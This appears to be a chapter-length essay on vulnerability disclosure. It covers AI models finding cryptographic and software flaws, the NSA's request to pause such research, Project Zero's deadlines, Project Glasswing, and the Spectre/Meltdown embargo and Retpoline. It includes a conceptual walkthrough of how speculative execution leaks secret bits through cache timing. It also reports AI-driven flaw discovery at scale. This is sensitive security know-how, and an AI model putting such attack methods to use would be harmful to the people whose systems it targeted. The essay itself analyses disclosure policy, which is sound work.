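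The model worked for about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) adds that it worked as a group of agents with limited guidance, and that people mostly managed the project and checked computations, with little cryptographic expertise. Skilled attackers had been scarce in the AES contest. At $100,000 for each serious attempt, a sponsor could pay for an attack on every entry in a contest for less than the cost of a small research center.

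Outsiders still have to check attacks found by AI. Green (2026), in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, says this is very easy for an attack like the one on HAWK, because whoever finds it can share a program that recovers keys from a weakened version of the scheme in a few hours. Anthropic also announced a faster attack on AES with some rounds removed, but nobody can confirm such an attack by running it to completion. A proof that a computer can verify helps, but people must still check that it proves the right statement.

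Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, nevertheless welcomed the timing. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, he argued that the best time for a powerful new means of public cryptanalysis to arrive is in the middle of a change from old systems to new ones. Designs that survive it will deserve more confidence, though he was counting on the new attackers to publish what they find.

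### Results the companies published and results they kept

Anthropic did publish its next major result. On November 16, 2026, it sent a collection of findings about lattices to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), 21 cryptographers who advise on how to disclose a break. It published the findings on November 30, and the group released an assessment the same day, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main finding was a quantum attack on some structured-lattice problems, of the family that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. If *n* is the size of each structured block and the number of blocks stays fixed, the attack's running time grows roughly as

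*n*<sup>log *n*</sup>

This is faster growth than any fixed power of *n* but much slower than the exponential growth cryptographers had hoped for. The standards are not broken, because ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and reach higher security by adding blocks, which greatly increases the computation the attack needs. CIRG estimated that attacking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations. But the group expects the attack to improve, and advised users to choose the highest security level that is practical for them and to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, as Google and Cloudflare had with SIKE. Anthropic found no better attack of any kind on unstructured lattices, which the group took as meaningful evidence for their security.

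Other discoveries stayed private. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the US government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. On December 2 the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, and mentioned recent discoveries by AI companies that affect systems now in use. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that these operators already faced a deadline of January 1. Eight companies, including Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, told everyone else to switch as soon as possible. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, wrote that his company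 had been briefed but could not yet give all the details, and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected.

The next day *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's summary of the story, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. Neither company confirmed the request.

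On December 5 the two companies published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly reported these to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, but did not mention a pause. They also said they would finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of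 2027, several years ahead of plan.

A Reuters story, carried on December 7 in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two unnamed sources who said that Google had paused too and that the NSA was considering lasting rules. Under those rules, people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would see any significant code-breaking result first, and companies would have to limit what their customers could do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

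### Whether to slow the research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography, argued against slowing down. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that a company should be careful about how it discloses a flaw in a system people use, and welcomes closer coordination with the security agencies, since defenders may need time to prepare. She objects to stopping the search for flaws. Confidence in a cipher comes from its surviving strong attacks, so a ban on attacks would leave everyone ignorant of which systems deserve it. Nor can anyone keep mathematics inside one country or a few laboratories. (She is a co-founder of Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products and appears in her article.)

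Officials who favor restriction fear theft. VandeHei reports that people in the intelligence agencies worry that China could steal the laboratories' work and use it to break encryption, and notes that the laboratories are responsible for their own security. The harm would also be harder to undo than a flaw in a browser, which a software company can repair, because nobody can re-encrypt messages that an adversary copied years ago. In Mosca's rule, a stolen attack immediately shortens *z*, the time until encryption can be broken, while *y*, the time needed to migrate, shrinks only as fast as thousands of organizations can replace their systems. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees the results.

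The strongest evidence against a pause is that two competitors separately found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that a third could do the same. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

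Goldwasser makes the stronger argument about research in general, but it does not settle what a company should do when it thinks it could finish a working attack on RSA by spending more on computers. Defenders can start replacing RSA without the finished attack, which would be valuable to a thief. A short pause before that last step, while the most important systems switch over, is easier to justify than requiring clearances for a whole field.

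### What silence is worth

Anthropic published its attack on HAWK, a design not yet in use, much as cryptanalysts had published theirs in the AES contest. Both companies handled findings about systems already in use differently. Contests for new designs may therefore remain fairly open, and benefit from attacks being easier to find, while the public learns less about the cryptography it already relies on.

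The loss is larger than the missing papers, because it also weakens the evidence from attacks that fail. Suppose the chance that a design has a serious flaw is *p*. A leading AI company attacks it, would find the flaw with probability *f*, and would publish what it found with probability *s*. If the public hears nothing, the chance that the design is flawed is

*p*(1 − *fs*) / (1 − *pfs*)

Suppose *p* is 20 percent and *f* is 90 percent. If the company always publishes the flaws it finds, silence lowers the chance of a flaw to about 2 percent. If it publishes them half the time, silence lowers the chance to 12 percent, and if it never does, the chance stays at 20 percent. The attack is the same in each case, but only the company and those it briefed know the result.

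People guess when they aren't told what has happened. Before the *Times* story, rumors spread online that Anthropic had broken RSA or another major cipher, and the value of bitcoin, which depends on elliptic-curve signatures, fell sharply after the NSA's announcement.

Academics cannot easily make up for what the companies withhold. They lack the unreleased models, and the safeguards meant to stop criminals from using commercial models to attack deployed systems may also stop researchers. CIRG asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. The public would learn something about *f* from such reports without attackers learning a method, though a company that left out one system would reveal that it had found an attack on it.

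If the NSA got a first look at newly found attacks, it would sometimes have a reason to leave a flaw unfixed, because it also breaks foreign systems. After Dual EC DRBG, many cryptographers would assume that it had done so. Requiring clearances would also hurt researchers from outside the United States. Geo News reports that some could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. The open contests depended on such researchers: Belgians designed AES, researchers in Leuven broke SIKE, and much of the team behind HAWK worked in the Netherlands.

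## Google Project Zero and the 90-day deadline

Cryptanalysts published attacks on the AES candidates before anyone was using them, but most software flaws are found in products already in use. Publishing a flaw at once can let criminals exploit it before a fix exists, but if the finder tells only the maker, the maker may be slow to fix it. The usual compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline.

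Project Zero, a team Google set up in 2014, made the 90-day deadline famous. Its researchers look for serious flaws in products from Apple, Microsoft, Samsung and other companies, as well as in Google's own.

### From secrecy to deadlines

In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, knocked out thousands of computers on the early internet. The US Defense Department responded by funding CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that took reports of security flaws and passed them to the products' makers, or vendors. In its early years CERT/CC generally kept a flaw secret until the vendor had a fix. Customers who didn't know about a flaw couldn't complain about it, and some vendors ignored the reports. Frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure, which meant publishing every detail of a flaw even if there was no fix. From 1993 many of them did so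 on a mailing list called Bugtraq, which got the vendors' attention but also gave attackers the details.

In October 2000 CERT/CC adopted a compromise under which it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after the first report, with or without a fix. Two international standards later described good practice for vendors. ISO/IEC 30111 (2013) covers investigating and fixing flaws, and ISO/IEC 29147 (2014) covers taking reports from outsiders and warning customers. Neither sets a date on which the finder may publish.

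For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose when to disclose a vulnerability. According to Project Zero (2019), many fixes took over six months and some never came, so Google's new Project Zero team began setting the disclosure date itself.

### One report from discovery to publication

On February 27, 2026, Project Zero reported a flaw in PowerVR graphics processors to Imagination Technologies, the British company that designs them. Other firms build these processors into phones and other devices. *Reporting Transparency*, Project Zero's public list of its reports, gives the date.

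Each report gives the vendor a detailed technical description and a notice of the deadline. The team keeps its own record hidden from the public, but within about a week it announces the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expires. Imagination's 90-day deadline expired on May 28.

Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, in force until November 2026, gave vendors 90 days to release a fix. If a vendor met that deadline, the team published the details 30 days after the fix, so that users had time to install it. Imagination met the deadline for two other PowerVR flaws from the same day, fixing both on day 84. A vendor that could deliver a fix by day 104 could ask for a 14-day grace period, in which case the team published the details on day 120. If the vendor had neither a fix nor a grace period, the team published them on day 90. Imagination fixed the third flaw on June 8, day 101, inside the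 grace window. With a grace period, publication was due on June 27.

The team gives a vendor only 7 days to fix a flaw that attackers are already using, plus a grace period of at most 3 days. If the vendor doesn't fix the flaw within 7 days, the team publishes the details immediately (Willis, 2021).

Imagination's June 8 fix could not protect phones until the companies that use its processors sent it to their customers. In early November the list still gave the first protected device as "Unknown". Willis (2025) calls this delay the upstream patch gap, and it was the main reason the team began in July 2025 to announce its reports early. A phone maker that sees a PowerVR entry can ask Imagination about it months before the details are public. Some vendors don't supply other companies that would need a warning, so an early announcement brings them only unwelcome attention. Willis accepted this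 drawback because those vendors received a minority of the reports, and he argued that an announcement without technical details would not help attackers.

Normally only Project Zero's members can read a report before publication, even when Google relies on the affected software, so Google gets no head start from the team's work. Without that rule, a rival would see every report to the team as a source of intelligence for Google.

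### Do deadlines make vendors faster?

Vendors nearly always fix flaws within the deadline or the grace period, which Project Zero introduced in February 2015. Of the 1,927 flaws it counted from then to July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period. The team published the remaining 60, or 3.1 percent, without a fix. The team also reports that one vendor became 40 percent faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

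By November 3, 2026, vendors had fixed 57 of the flaws the team reported that year, in a median time of 42 days. The median will rise as vendors fix the flaws still open. Six flaws had passed their deadline without a fix, and five of those were in Google's own Android software or Pixel phones. Two of the Pixel flaws had gone unfixed since March 17.

Vendors might have fixed many of these flaws just as quickly with no deadline. To isolate the effect of publicity, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the website that ran Bugtraq. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch for an unpatched flaw at any given moment. If a vendor had a 1 percent chance of releasing a patch on any given day, it would take 69 days to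 reach an even chance of a patch. If disclosure raised the daily chance to 2.5 percent, it would take 28 days. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, estimated that instant disclosure brings a patch forward by almost 29 days.

The result depends on the statistical model. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, plotted the study's data from 2001 to 2003 and found that the raw curves did not support the popular belief that publicity makes vendors fix flaws faster. Raw curves can mislead because finders may be more careful to keep the worst flaws private, and the 2010 study found that vendors respond faster to severe flaws. But that study measured what vendors did once a flaw was public, whereas Project Zero relies mainly on the threat of publication. The software industry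 has also changed a great deal since 2003.

Competition also affects how quickly vendors patch. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) examined flaws that several vendors shared. It found that a vendor's patching time depended on the other firms with the same flaw, including firms that sold to entirely different markets.

Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* found that when code to exploit a flaw was published early, organizations took about 10 days longer on average to fix the flaw, and tools to detect attacks arrived later. Among flaws that attackers used, those with published exploit code saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity. The difference in attack activity may be partly because people write and publish code for the flaws that most interest attackers. Still, the finding on fix times doesn't support the idea that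 publishing more detail about a flaw, up to a working attack, always leads to faster fixes.

### Why finders report and vendors fix

In terms of the two-firm model, Google gives up very little (*G*) when it tells Apple about an iPhone flaw, apart from its researchers' salaries. It could also lose a good deal from a disaster at Apple (*L*), because people reach its search engine and email through other companies' phones and computers.

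The vendor pays the cost of the fix, *K*, and without publicity it may judge the risk too small to justify that cost. A deadline gives it more reason to act. Once the details are public, an unfixed flaw is more likely to cause a disaster, so the fix reduces the risk by more (a larger *d*). Customers can also see which vendors failed to act. Users benefit only when they install the fix, and they bear most of the harm if an attack comes first.

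Independent finders need other rewards. Publishing their findings builds their reputation, and many companies also pay bug bounties for reported flaws. Netscape offered bounties for its browser in 1995, and Apple raised its top award to $2 million in 2025. The finder faces Arrow's paradox, because once the company has read the report, it no longer needs to pay. Published prices reduce this risk, and a company that cheats finders will soon receive fewer reports. Companies also compete with brokers who buy flaws for governments, which want the flaws to stay unfixed.

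People who find flaws also need to know that nobody will sue or prosecute them. In 2008 a court stopped three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from giving a talk on flaws in Boston's transit fare cards, and lifted the order ten days later. Many bounty programs now promise not to take legal action against people who follow their rules. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge researchers who act in good faith, although that does not prevent private lawsuits. In Britain, a proposal to reform the Computer Misuse Act was active in September 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research.

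Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required any company that sells software or connected devices in the EU to tell the authorities when it learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. The company has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the company must also inform affected users. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

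An ordinary report from Project Zero does not trigger these duties, because nobody is known to be exploiting the flaw. While the EU was still negotiating the law, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that it would give governments a store of unfixed flaws, which spies could steal or the governments could use themselves. The final text lets a national team delay passing a notification to other countries if it has security grounds for doing so. From December 2027 the Act will also require vendors to have a policy on coordinated disclosure.

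### Objections to a fixed date

Vendors' oldest complaint is that publishing an unfixed flaw endangers their customers. In January 2015 Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft said that keeping to Google's timetable might hurt its customers. The next month Project Zero added the 14-day grace period and stopped letting deadlines fall on weekends and public holidays, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015).

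The team argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws makes little difference to attackers. A modern attack usually needs a chain of several flaws, and each report typically describes only one. Anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the chain could probably find a replacement for that one too. This argument was reasonable when such work took weeks of expert labor, but AI has weakened it.

Another objection is that deadlines lead vendors to fix the flaws Project Zero reports before worse ones reported by people who set no deadline. The team admits that some vendors do this, and it proposes that more researchers set deadlines, so that vendors would have to rank flaws by the harm they could do. That works only if vendors have enough engineers to deal with all the reports.

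Hardware makers say a chip takes longer to replace than a browser. Project Zero applies the same deadline to them and says the deadline has pushed them to invest more in security. By July 2025, it had extended 10 of 2,103 deadlines. The longest extension, to 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws shared by rival chip makers.

When a vendor denies that a flaw matters and refuses to fix it, Project Zero publishes the details along with its own assessment of the vendor's response. Publication does no harm if the vendor is right, and it lets everyone see the mistake if the vendor is wrong. The team says vendors have judged its reports more carefully as a result.

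### Project Glasswing and flaws found in bulk

AI has led to an excess of flaw reports, which used to be scarce. On August 25, 2026, Project Zero filed 14 reports on the code that Apple's products use to read image files. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

The largest effort of this kind began on April 7, 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release and that later found the attack on HAWK. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the terms. Eleven partners, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use the model to find flaws in their own systems, as could more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage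 credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source groups, whose software is free for anyone to use and change. In June it invited about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Google trains models that compete directly with Anthropic's, but Anthropic still gave it early access to a model that was a better tool for finding software flaws. Anthropic could do this because it let partners use the model without revealing how it was made. The partners could judge the model by the flaws it found, so Arrow's information paradox (buyers can't judge information until they have it) hardly arose.

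At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the program. Anthropic said the partners had asked for this because they feared exposing sensitive flaws and becoming targets. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the rule in May, as lawmakers and others argued that it put smaller organizations at a disadvantage. Partners may now share findings with anyone, provided they give vendors time to fix the flaws.

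Anthropic reported that by May 22 it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Anthropic model had helped it find in a previous version. The newer model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.

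In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier, one of Twofish's designers, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also called the data fishy because vendors had fixed almost none of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details. His claim about the model is weak. Outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the findings that Mythos had rated high or critical in open-source software. They confirmed that 90.6 percent were real, though only 62.4 percent were high or critical. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks.

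Anthropic has a partial answer to the complaint about secrecy. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the details. Once the details are public, anyone can use the hash to check that Anthropic has not altered them. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether the flaw is real.

Schneier was right about the fixes. At the time of the May report, maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, had fixed 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic said this was partly because it had only recently started reporting, but the backlog remained after the 90-day deadlines for those reports had passed. Anthropic says that by November 2 it had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities to 680 projects, and that maintainers had fixed 629, or 12 percent. It had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without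 an independent check, so some may be false alarms. Some maintainers had already asked it to slow down. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying bug bounties at the end of January 2026 because they were getting so many worthless AI-written reports.

### Shorter deadlines

More flaws would seem to call for more time, but Google and Anthropic are both giving vendors less. The argument for 90 days assumed that the finder was probably the only person who knew, as a security researcher quoted in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* points out. If attackers have the same daily chance *h* of finding a flaw for themselves, the chance that they have it after *t* days is

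1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*t*</sup>

Suppose *h*, the daily chance that a flaw is rediscovered, is 0.1 percent. The chance of rediscovery within 90 days is then about 9 percent, and secrecy has probably protected users. If AI raises *h* to 1 percent, the chance is about 26 percent within 30 days and 60 percent within 90. Nobody has published a reliable figure for *h*, though Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscoveries as models improve.

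On November 13, 2026, Project Zero dropped the grace period and the extra 30 days for users to install a fix. It now publishes vulnerability details at a set deadline, whether or not a fix exists, and that deadline will get shorter in 2027 and again in 2028.

| Vendor releases a fix on | Details public under the old rules | From November 13, 2026 | From February 2, 2027 | From January 3, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
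| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30, before the fix |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60, before the fix | Day 30, before the fix |
| Day 101 | Day 120, with a grace period | Day 90, before the fix | Day 60, before the fix | Day 30, before the fix |

For now, vendors that fix a flaw before day 60 get more time before publication than they used to. The later steps are much stricter. By early November, vendors had fixed 57 of the flaws from 2026, 36 of them within 60 days and only 19 within 30. Project Zero is cutting the deadline in stages because vendors said that some of them might give up on meeting it if it were cut all at once.

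In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic announced that it will cut its own deadline from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest, starting January 1, 2027. Silvanovich rejects setting deadlines by severity because a flaw's severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find it. But severity does affect how much damage they can do, and Anthropic's rule accounts for that.

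Silvanovich and Anthropic also disagree about when to publish the details of a flaw after it is fixed. Silvanovich argues that attackers with AI can work out the flaw from the fix almost immediately, so withholding the details gives users a false sense of safety. Anthropic will still generally wait 30 days. The wait protects users only from the shrinking number of attackers who cannot work out the flaw themselves.

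Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* leaves room for negotiation. It allows a 14-day extension for vendors who are making progress, and the company tries to agree on a pace before it sends a project many reports. Anthropic has already been more lenient than its old policy required. In November 2026 it admitted that it had not published some high- and critical-severity flaws past their 90-day deadline, and gave the maintainers another 30 days. If Anthropic keeps letting deadlines pass, vendors will stop believing them.

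But publishing on time might not have produced many more fixes. A deadline works on Microsoft because the company can reassign engineers and could lose customers, while a volunteer who maintains a free program in the evenings may have neither. Anthropic includes a proposed fix with its reports where it can, and in August it set up a $35 million fund, paid in credits for using its models, to help open-source developers repair flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Credits can help a volunteer write a patch, but somebody still has to check that it works and doesn't break anything else.

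## Spectre and Meltdown, a flaw shared by rival chip makers

Most flaw reports go from one finder to one vendor, but on June 1, 2017, Jann Horn of Project Zero sent the same report to three competitors, Intel, AMD and Arm, because their processors shared a kind of flaw. Protecting users also took work from the makers of operating systems, browsers and computers, and from cloud companies, which rent out computing power. Many of these companies were also rivals, and they worked under an embargo, an agreed period of secrecy, which collapsed after seven months. During the embargo Google invented a defense called Retpoline, and it gave the design away.

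### How a wrong guess leaks a secret

A processor is much faster than the main memory that holds its data. According to Horn (2018), fetching an item from main memory typically takes more than 100 processor cycles. To avoid idling, a modern processor predicts what the program will do next and starts on it, which engineers call speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results.

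But the data the processor fetched along the way stays in the cache, a small, fast memory close to it. As in the timing attacks on AES software, a program can tell which data is in the cache by how quickly that data arrives.

Suppose an attacker wants one bit of a password that their program isn't allowed to read. The attacker tricks the processor into guessing that the read is allowed. Acting on that guess, it reads the bit, then fetches item A if the bit is 0 or item B if it is 1. The processor soon detects the mistake and discards the bit, but A or B remains in the cache. The attacker times a fetch of each, and the faster one reveals the bit. Horn used this method to read about 2,000 bytes a second from the protected memory of an Intel machine.

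Horn described three variants. In the first, the processor wrongly guesses that a program will stay within the limits of a list. In the second, the attacker misleads the processor about where another program will jump next. Other researchers, who had found the flaws independently, named these two Spectre. Horn showed that the first worked on chips designed by Intel, AMD and Arm. The third variant, Meltdown, lets an ordinary program read the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. According to Communications of the ACM, it affected most Intel processors and some Arm designs, but apparently none from AMD.

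An attacker has to run code on the victim's machine, which is often easy. Cloud companies run different customers' programs on the same computer, and *Spectre Attacks* (2018) showed that even JavaScript, the code that web pages run in a browser, could carry out the attack.

### Who learned of the flaws, and when

Project Zero's usual 90-day deadline would have fallen on August 30. Google extended it to January 9, 2018, after consulting the companies working on fixes. The dates below come mainly from a timeline in *Kernel hacking behind closed doors* (Gleixner, 2019). Gleixner helps maintain the kernel of Linux, the free operating system that runs many of the world's servers.

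| Who learned | When | Time before the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, AMD and Arm | June 1, 2017 | 7 months |
| Microsoft and Apple | August | About 5 months |
| Red Hat and SUSE, which sell versions of Linux | September | About 4 months |
| Linux maintainers, about part of Meltdown | October | 2 to 3 months |
| Computer makers that received a confidential Intel memo | November 29 | 5 weeks |
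| Linux maintainers, about Spectre | December 21 | 13 days |
| Smaller cloud companies and US government response teams | January 3, 2018 | None |

Google let the chip makers decide who else to tell, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*. AMD told nobody, so Intel made most of those decisions. In a letter to a House committee, Intel (2018) said it had told only companies that could help it protect users. A core group developed the fixes, and then certain customers, including computer makers and cloud providers, tested and installed them. The customers had to agree to keep quiet until January 9.

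Intel's method worked for large companies with which it already had contracts, but it suited Linux badly because developers from many organizations write Linux together. According to eWeek, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, complained at a conference that Intel had kept SUSE, Red Hat and Canonical apart, never told Oracle, and shut out Debian, a widely used version of Linux that no company owns. Each vendor came up with its own solution, and Intel let the developers talk to one another only in the last week of December. In *Handling of embargoed security issues*, Lutomirski (2018) wrote that very few independent Linux developers had been told in good time.

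The US Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from news reports, although Intel had already told Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, according to Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*. CERT/CC, which coordinates flaw reports, found out when the public did. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers slam private sector for Meltdown and Spectre secrecy* notes that senators later questioned 12 companies, and only IBM reported having contacted the government before January 3.

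### The patches that gave the secret away

The companies limited who knew about the flaw to prevent leaks, but outsiders worked it out from the fixes. Linux developers have to publish their changes, and from October they were discussing a large one called KAISER. Researchers in Graz, Austria, had designed it against a lesser weakness that let attackers find out where the kernel sits in memory. Taipei Times (2018) reports that the researchers did not yet know it would also help stop Meltdown. KAISER hides nearly all of the kernel's memory while an ordinary program runs, so the processor cannot read that memory by mistake.

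In November an outside researcher, Alex Ionescu, spotted a similar change in a test version of Windows. People began to ask why rival operating systems were making the same drastic change. By early January some of these people had built working examples of the flaw, according to two Google engineers in the Google Cloud Platform Podcast episode *CPU Vulnerability Security with Matt Linton and Paul Turner*. The British technology site The Register broke the story on January 2, and the companies published the next day, six days earlier than planned.

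### Retpoline

Spectre's second variant was the hardest to stop. For several months Google expected to have to switch off the processor features that made the attack possible, and doing so slowed many applications considerably. Treynor Sloss (2018) describes in *Protecting our Google Cloud customers from new vulnerabilities without impacting performance* how Paul Turner, a Google software engineer, then found a way to protect programs without changing the hardware.

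The attack exploits indirect branches, which are jumps whose destination a program works out as it runs. The processor guesses the destination from earlier jumps, and an attacker can plant misleading ones. Turner, in *Retpoline*, replaces each of these jumps with a return, the instruction that normally takes a program back to where it was before it called a subroutine. Processors guess the destinations of returns from a separate, private list of recent calls. The replacement code has three steps:

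1. It makes a call. The processor records the address to return to in its private list and also in the program's own memory. That address leads to a loop that does nothing.
2. It overwrites the copy in the program's memory with the real destination.
3. It executes a return. The processor guesses from its private list and goes round the harmless loop until it has read the real destination from memory, then abandons the loop and goes there.

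The processor still guesses, but the attacker no longer controls the guess. The name combines "return" and "trampoline".

Google could have kept Retpoline, a small safety breakthrough, to itself. Its cloud would then have run faster than those of competitors who had to switch features off, so Google gave up a real advantage, *G*, by sharing it. But Google also depends on other companies' security. Matt Linton, who manages Google's response to security incidents, said he worked on an Apple laptop, so he needed Apple to be secure to keep Google secure. Google's cloud customers also run operating systems that Google doesn't write.

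Treynor Sloss says Google shared the method with industry partners as soon as Turner had created it, though he does not name them. Turner offered it to Linux developers early on January 4, in a discussion that included engineers from Amazon, Intel and Red Hat. Google's license permanently lets anyone use and change the code for free. A version was already available for GCC, a free compiler (a program that turns source code into machine instructions), and another was under review for LLVM, its main free alternative.

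Adoption in Linux was quick and chaotic. Gleixner counted three competing sets of Spectre patches, all broken, and developers argued because they lacked basic information about the processors. After ten days he judged that they had covered the main targets and told everyone to take the weekend off. Intel's own guidance, *Retpoline*, explains that some of its processors also need new microcode, the low-level instructions built into a chip.

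A company could apply Retpoline by recompiling its software, without rewriting the source code. An alignment method that required a competitor to retrain its model would cost far more to adopt.

### What the fixes cost

Retpoline slows some operations because the processor can no longer usefully predict where the protected jumps will go. In Turner's tests on Intel processors, the time for a protected jump was within a few cycles of that for an ordinary jump with prediction switched off. Programmers can recover some of the lost speed by having the program check for the most likely destination first and go there directly. Treynor Sloss reported "almost no performance loss" with such improvements and said Google had received no support requests about any of the updates.

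That is weak evidence, since Google was reassuring its customers at the time, and a customer may not notice a program running slightly slower. Exoscale, a small European cloud company, acknowledged in *Spectre and Meltdown final update* that the full set of fixes slowed some kinds of work. Manion (2018), in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, told the Senate that the updates significantly slowed busy servers and that some owners might have to buy more servers. A company with 10,000 fully loaded servers would need more than 500 extra machines to make up for a 5 percent slowdown.

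Cloud companies had good reason to install the updates, because strangers run code on their machines. The case was less clear for others. Manion, who led vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, advised users to consider carefully whether they needed the updates. He said that individuals might gain little security from them, and that operators of industrial systems should not install them without significant testing.

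cyber.wtf's *In debt to Retpoline* (2018) describes widespread use of retpoline as a technical debt for chip designers. When software relies on how today's processors predict returns, designers have less freedom to change that behavior later.

### Protection or a head start?

Intel argued that secrecy had protected users. It knew of no attacks, and fixes were ready when the news broke. It said that telling more companies would not have produced the fixes any sooner and would have made a leak more likely. Manion partly agreed. He called the process "reasonably successful" because competitors had cooperated and the largest providers had protected many users at once, but he thought it was too secretive. Publishing on August 30 would probably have been worse, since Google did not begin installing its first fixes until September.

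But secrecy gave less protection than Intel's account implies. Several other teams found the flaws before publication, so criminals or spies could have found them too. An attack that only reads memory may leave little trace, so the absence of known attacks is less reassuring.

Turner denied that Google had sought an advantage and said it had begun work on fixes at the same time as other companies. Google still had a head start over cloud companies outside the group, because it had protected all its cloud services by December. Smaller competitors started in January with almost no information, and six of them (DigitalOcean, Linode, OVH, Packet, Scaleway and Vultr) began pooling what they knew. Digital Journal reports that the effort grew to more than 25 companies in a shared chat channel, which Amazon's cloud business later joined. A director at Linode called the links they exchanged "absolutely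 critical".

Intel said it told larger cloud companies about the flaw so they would have time to install a fix. Its reasoning explains why it did not ask small cloud companies to invent a fix, but not why they got no time to install one. The small companies' customers also shared machines with strangers, so those customers were among the people most at risk.

More notice might not have spared them trouble, though, because companies that had known for months also released bad fixes. Intel's microcode made some computers unstable. Microsoft's first Meltdown update for Windows 7 let any user read the kernel's memory and take over the machine, and another Microsoft update stopped some AMD computers from starting.

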